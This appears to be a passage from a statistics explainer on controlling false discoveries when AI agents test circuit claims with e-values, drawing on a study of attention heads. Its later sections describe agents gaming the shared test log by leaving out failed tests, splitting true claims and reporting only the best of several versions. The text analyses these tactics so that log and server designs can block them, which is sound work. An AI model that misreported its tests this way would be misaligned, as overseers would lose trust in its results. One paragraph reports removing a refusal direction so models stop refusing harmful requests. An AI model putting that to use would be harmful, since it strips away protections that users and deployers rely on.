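Accounting for conflicts between tests lowers power, because the thresholds shrink towards those of alpha-spending as more tests conflict. If all the agents keep testing the same stored activations, every test may conflict with every other, and discoveries never refill the error budget. Zrnic and colleagues therefore also describe testing in small batches, where tests within a batch can share data but each new batch uses fresh data. Agents could do this by using a new set of sealed prompts each round, which would end the conflict with earlier rounds.

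The main guarantee is for a modified FDR, which is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries, with an empty list counted as one discovery. The guarantee for the ordinary FDR requires independence when tests overlap. Zrnic and colleagues note that lists from separate teams can be merged without losing control of the modified rate, but this works only if the lists are rarely empty. In the earlier example where 90 of 100 agents had nothing to find, each agent's modified rate was within 5%, but 31% of the merged list was false. Having all the agents draw on one budget is safer.

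### E-values and stopping at any time

Ordinary p-values also require an agent to decide in advance how many prompts to use, since stopping at the first significant result inflates the false-positive rate. E-values don't have this restriction. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

One way to build an e-value is to bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose an agent claims that copying in the activations of certain attention heads changes the model's answer on more than 90% of prompts. It starts with 1, multiplies by 0.95/0.90 (about 1.056) after every success, and multiplies by 0.05/0.10 (0.5) after every failure. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

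$$0.9\times\frac{0.95}{0.90}+0.1\times\frac{0.05}{0.10}=1$$

and if the rate is lower, the average is below 1. The agent therefore can't expect to gain from a false claim. If the claim is true by a good margin, the gains compound, and 56 successes in a row bring the e-value to 20.

*Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2024) explains that the average value of a bet of this kind is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, no matter when the agent decides to stop. A non-negative number with an average of at most 1 can be 20 or more at most 5% of the time, so rejecting at 20 is a valid test at the 0.05 level. The agent can check the value after every prompt, stop as soon as the value reaches 20, or collect more prompts the next day. Each prompt must still be a new random draw that the agent could not foresee.

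E-values are more flexible than p-values, but they give weaker evidence when the sample size is fixed anyway. A result 2.8 standard errors from zero in the predicted direction has a one-sided p-value of 0.0026. An e-value designed for an effect of exactly that size would be about 50, which is as strong as a p-value of 0.02.

### A correction that allows any dependence

The e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg, called e-BH, sorts $m$ e-values from largest to smallest. For a target FDR of $q$, it accepts the $k$ largest if each of them is at least

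$$\frac{m}{qk}$$

and uses the largest $k$ for which this is true. With 1,000 tests and a target of 10%, ten discoveries require an e-value of at least 1,000 each. A single discovery would require 10,000, while a hundred would require only 100 each.

The proof that e-BH keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below $q$ starts with the $k$ claims that pass. Each false one contributes $1/k$ to that share and has an e-value of at least $m/(qk)$, so $1/k$ is at most $q/m$ times its e-value. The false share is therefore at most $q/m$ times the sum of the e-values of the true null hypotheses. There are at most $m$ of these e-values, and each has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most $q$. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values however the tests depend on each other, so e-BH needs no assumption about shared activations. Benjamini–Yekutieli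 gives the same protection for p-values, but with 1,000 tests its thresholds are about 7.5 times stricter than those of Benjamini–Hochberg.

Xu and Ramdas extended this idea to a growing stream with a method called e-LOND. The $t$-th test gets a threshold of

$$\alpha_t = q\,\gamma_t\,(\text{discoveries so far}+1)$$

where the weights $\gamma_t$ are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. A claim passes if its e-value reaches $1/\alpha_t$. With $q=0.05$ and $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$, the hundredth test needs an e-value of 202,000 if there have been no discoveries, and 10,100 if there have been 19. These numbers are less forbidding than they look, because evidence for a true claim multiplies with every prompt. Reaching 202,000 takes only about four times as many prompts as reaching 20.

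A version of e-LOND for overlapping tests counts only the discoveries of finished tests. Unlike Zrnic and colleagues' conflict-set method, it doesn't have to ignore finished tests on the same data. In simulations with 1,000 tests, e-LOND found more real effects than the conflict-set method when each test could depend on the previous 150 to 250 or more, and fewer when there was less dependence. E-LOND can handle any relationship between tests, but each e-value must be valid on its own, so it can't come from the prompts that suggested the claim.

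### How many false claims an estimate lets through

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies e-values to claims about attention heads. A typical claim is that some set of at most three heads is sufficient for the name-completion task. Each trial uses two prompts that differ in the repeated name and so have different correct answers. The researchers run the model on one prompt, but replace the chosen heads' outputs at the last token with those from the other prompt. The trial succeeds if the model then ranks the other prompt's answer higher. A set is sufficient if its success rate is above a threshold, such as 90%.

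They first used GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, where they could check the claims exactly. For each model, they measured all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 prompt pairs. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's success rate, so that the claim was false. The usual practice is to estimate each set's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any estimate clears the threshold. This accepted the false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts. It still accepted them 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts, because the standard error of a 95% success rate is then about half a percentage point, as large as the gap. The e-value method accepted none of these claims in 3,600 simulated audits.

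### Ten training runs of one model

The next experiment used ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed. The fully trained models completed names with 91% to 99% accuracy, but their circuits differed. At a threshold of 90%, the smallest sufficient set had one head in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest set found had five heads. The best single head succeeded on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another.

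The circuit also changed during training. In the run the researchers followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over those steps, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set found changed size twelve times between successive checkpoints. A claim about a circuit therefore has to include the checkpoint as well as the training run, even when the model's accuracy has barely changed.

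He and colleagues used these runs, at 56 checkpoints and on four tasks, to create 855 false claims. Each stated that one head fewer than the smallest sufficient set found would be enough. They counted a claim as false if none of the sets of that size proposed by the search cleared the threshold. They had tested every head for the single-head claims, but for larger sets, one that the search never proposed might still have been sufficient.

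| Method | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| The search's own estimate, from the 256 prompt pairs it searched | 151 of 855 (18%) |
| A new estimate from 100 prompts | 12% |
| A new estimate from 2,000 prompts | 3.1% |
| E-value method | 0.1% |

The search's estimate did worst because it was circular. Estimates from new prompts removed that bias but were still noisy. Relying on them meant accepting 38% of the claims that were false by at most two percentage points when there were 100 new prompts, and 15% when there were 2,000. The e-value method accepted each false claim in at most 2.0% of its simulated audits, well below the 5% it allows.

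### 220 certified claims about seven models

He and colleagues then tested claims about seven instruction-tuned models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, whose correct answers they could not look up. The tasks were completing names, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, they followed these steps:

1. A search on 256 prompt pairs proposed small sets of heads.
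2. A pilot on up to 4,000 further pairs estimated how often each set succeeded.
3. The researchers registered the claims, up to six candidate sets for each and the predicted number of trials, in a file whose hash they kept.
4. They ran new trials, each on a freshly drawn prompt pair, until the e-value reached 20 or the budget ran out.
5. They checked each certified set on 5,000 to 20,000 more pairs.

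They registered 224 claims and tested 223, leaving out one they expected to exceed its budget. The tests certified 220, after between 32 and 45,329 trials each. All 220 sets also exceeded their thresholds in the final check, though five did so by too small a margin to be conclusive. The three failures all involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. After 200,000 trials each, the sets they had tested most had success rates of 98.04% to 98.10%, too close to the threshold for the tests to settle the claims.

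The cost depends mainly on this gap. For a threshold $\tau$ and a true success rate $\mu$, any method that is sure to certify a true claim at the 5% level needs on average at least

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}}$$

trials. With a threshold of 90%, that is about 58 trials if the true rate is 98%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. The pilots made the cost fairly predictable, and 89% of the certified claims fell within a range meant to cover 80%.

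Each of the 220 certificates has an e-value of at least 20, so e-BH also bounds the expected share of false certificates at 224/(220 × 20), or 5.1%. This holds even if the errors in different claims are related.

A similar method worked for the refusal of harmful requests. In the five models that refused most such requests, 120 to 200 trials were enough to certify that removing one direction prevented refusal in more than 90% of cases. The models refused 65% to 91% of 572 harmful requests before the certified direction was removed and at most 1.4% afterward. The researchers counted a response as a refusal only if its first 12 tokens contained a typical refusal phrase.

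### Why the search cannot spoil the guarantee

The search can use any method, including one that overfits badly. Only trials that begin after the search proposes a set of heads count as evidence for that set, and the search can't see the prompts for those trials. If the set is not sufficient, its e-value averages at most 1, however the search chose it. A poor search wastes trials on sets that fail, but the chance of a false certificate is still at most 5%.

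Trying several sets for one claim would make a false positive more likely, so the method combines their e-values in a weighted average. The $j$-th set has weight $1/(j(j+1))$, or 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Because the weights add up to at most 1, the average is also an e-value. If only one set has any evidence behind it, that set would need an e-value of 40 if it were first, or 840 if it were sixth, to bring the average to 20. The correction doesn't depend on how many sets the search could have proposed, which was about $10^{26}$ for some claims. Giving all possible sets equal weight would have required a median of 3.4 times as many trials.

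This works for claims that some set is sufficient. To show that no smaller set is sufficient, the researchers have to rule out every smaller set. They did this for all pairs of heads in some models, which took 110,000 to 330,000 trials per model and task. At a 90% threshold, the two kinds of claim together established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set in six of the 16 combinations.

### What the certificates do not cover

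Each certificate establishes sufficiency only on a defined distribution of prompts. The name-completion prompts come from 12 templates, and the claim could fail on sentences written another way. "Sufficient" also means only that copying those heads' outputs at the last token usually switches which of two given answers the model ranks higher. It doesn't mean that the model needs these heads, no other set would work, or anyone knows what the heads compute. In one model, the correct multiple-choice answer was the most likely next token on only 7% of prompts, even though the model nearly always ranked it above the one alternative it was compared with.

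The success rate of 220 out of 223 also doesn't show how well the method rejects false claims. The researchers registered only claims whose best set had already cleared the threshold in the pilot, so most were probably true. The simulated audits with known answers are much better evidence of that ability.

The 224 claims overlap heavily too. Each of the 16 combinations contributed one claim for each of seven thresholds at each of two set sizes, and a set that succeeds more than 95% of the time also supports the claims at 90% and 80%. The 5.1% bound allows an average of about 11 false claims among the 220. The false claims could all be at the highest thresholds, where claims are most informative.

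### What the test log must record

All these methods depend on a log that every agent uses. Thompson and colleagues note that alpha-debt needs only the number of earlier tests, alpha-spending needs every threshold used, and alpha-investing needs every result in order. The methods for overlapping tests need more:

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, with its null hypothesis and minimum effect size | Recognising repeated claims |
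| When the agent proposed the claim, and when the prompts were drawn | Excluding evidence that the agent used to choose the claim |
| When the test started and finished | Working out which tests overlapped |
| The threshold, fixed at the start | Charging the budget |
| Which prompts and stored activations it used | Finding tests that share data |
| The final p-value or e-value, even if the agent gave up | Counting all tests and refilling the budget correctly |

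No log can cover the tests that agents run privately on their own copies of stored activations. But if the server that holds the sealed prompts also runs and logs the final tests, private searches don't raise the error rate, because they only suggest claims for the server to test.

### Omitted failures

If the log leaves out failures, alpha-debt undercounts the tests and becomes too lenient, though it still gives fewer false positives than no correction. The effect on alpha-investing is worse, because failures no longer reduce the budget while discoveries keep refilling it. In the numerical example, logging only successes would soon raise the threshold almost to 0.05.

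The e-BH bound also depends on the total number of tests. If He and colleagues had tested 2,240 claims to get their 220 certificates and logged only 224 of them, they would still have reported a bound of 5.1%, although the correct bound would have been 51%.

The server can prevent this by deducting each test's share of the budget before it reveals the result. A test that the agent never reports then still uses its share and adds nothing back. For e-BH, the server can count every missing result as an e-value of zero.

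### Split and duplicated claims

Agents can also make a list of claims look more accurate by splitting true claims into smaller ones. Suppose a list has 16 true claims and 4 false ones, so 20% are false. If the agents divide each true claim into five, for example by reporting every head in a circuit separately, the list has 80 true claims and 4 false ones, and the share of false claims drops below 5%, even though the agents have found nothing new and corrected nothing. If discoveries refill the budget, the 64 extra discoveries would also make later thresholds more lenient. Claims that follow from one another should therefore be grouped in the log, and each group should refill the budget only once.

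An agent might instead test 20 versions of one claim and report the best. The average of the 20 e-values is a valid e-value, but the largest is not. If only one version has any evidence behind it, its e-value must be 400 for the average to reach 20.

Suppose ten agents test the same claim and each gets an e-value of 2. If they used separate random prompts, their e-values can be multiplied to give 1,024, which is strong evidence. If they all ran the same test on the same prompts, the combined e-value is still 2. Multiplying is valid only if the log includes every agent that tested the claim, because agents that found evidence against it have e-values below 1, which would reduce the product.

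Repeating a failed test can be legitimate. Robertson and colleagues point out that an agent may test the same p-value again later, when the budget allows a higher threshold, as long as it decides to do so knowing only that the first attempt failed. The second attempt uses some of the budget, like any other test. With e-values, the agent can add new prompts and continue from where it stopped, provided that the log links the new test to the earlier claim and the agent can't reset the e-value to 1. Because agents can reword a claim, the log should match claims by component, intervention and measure.
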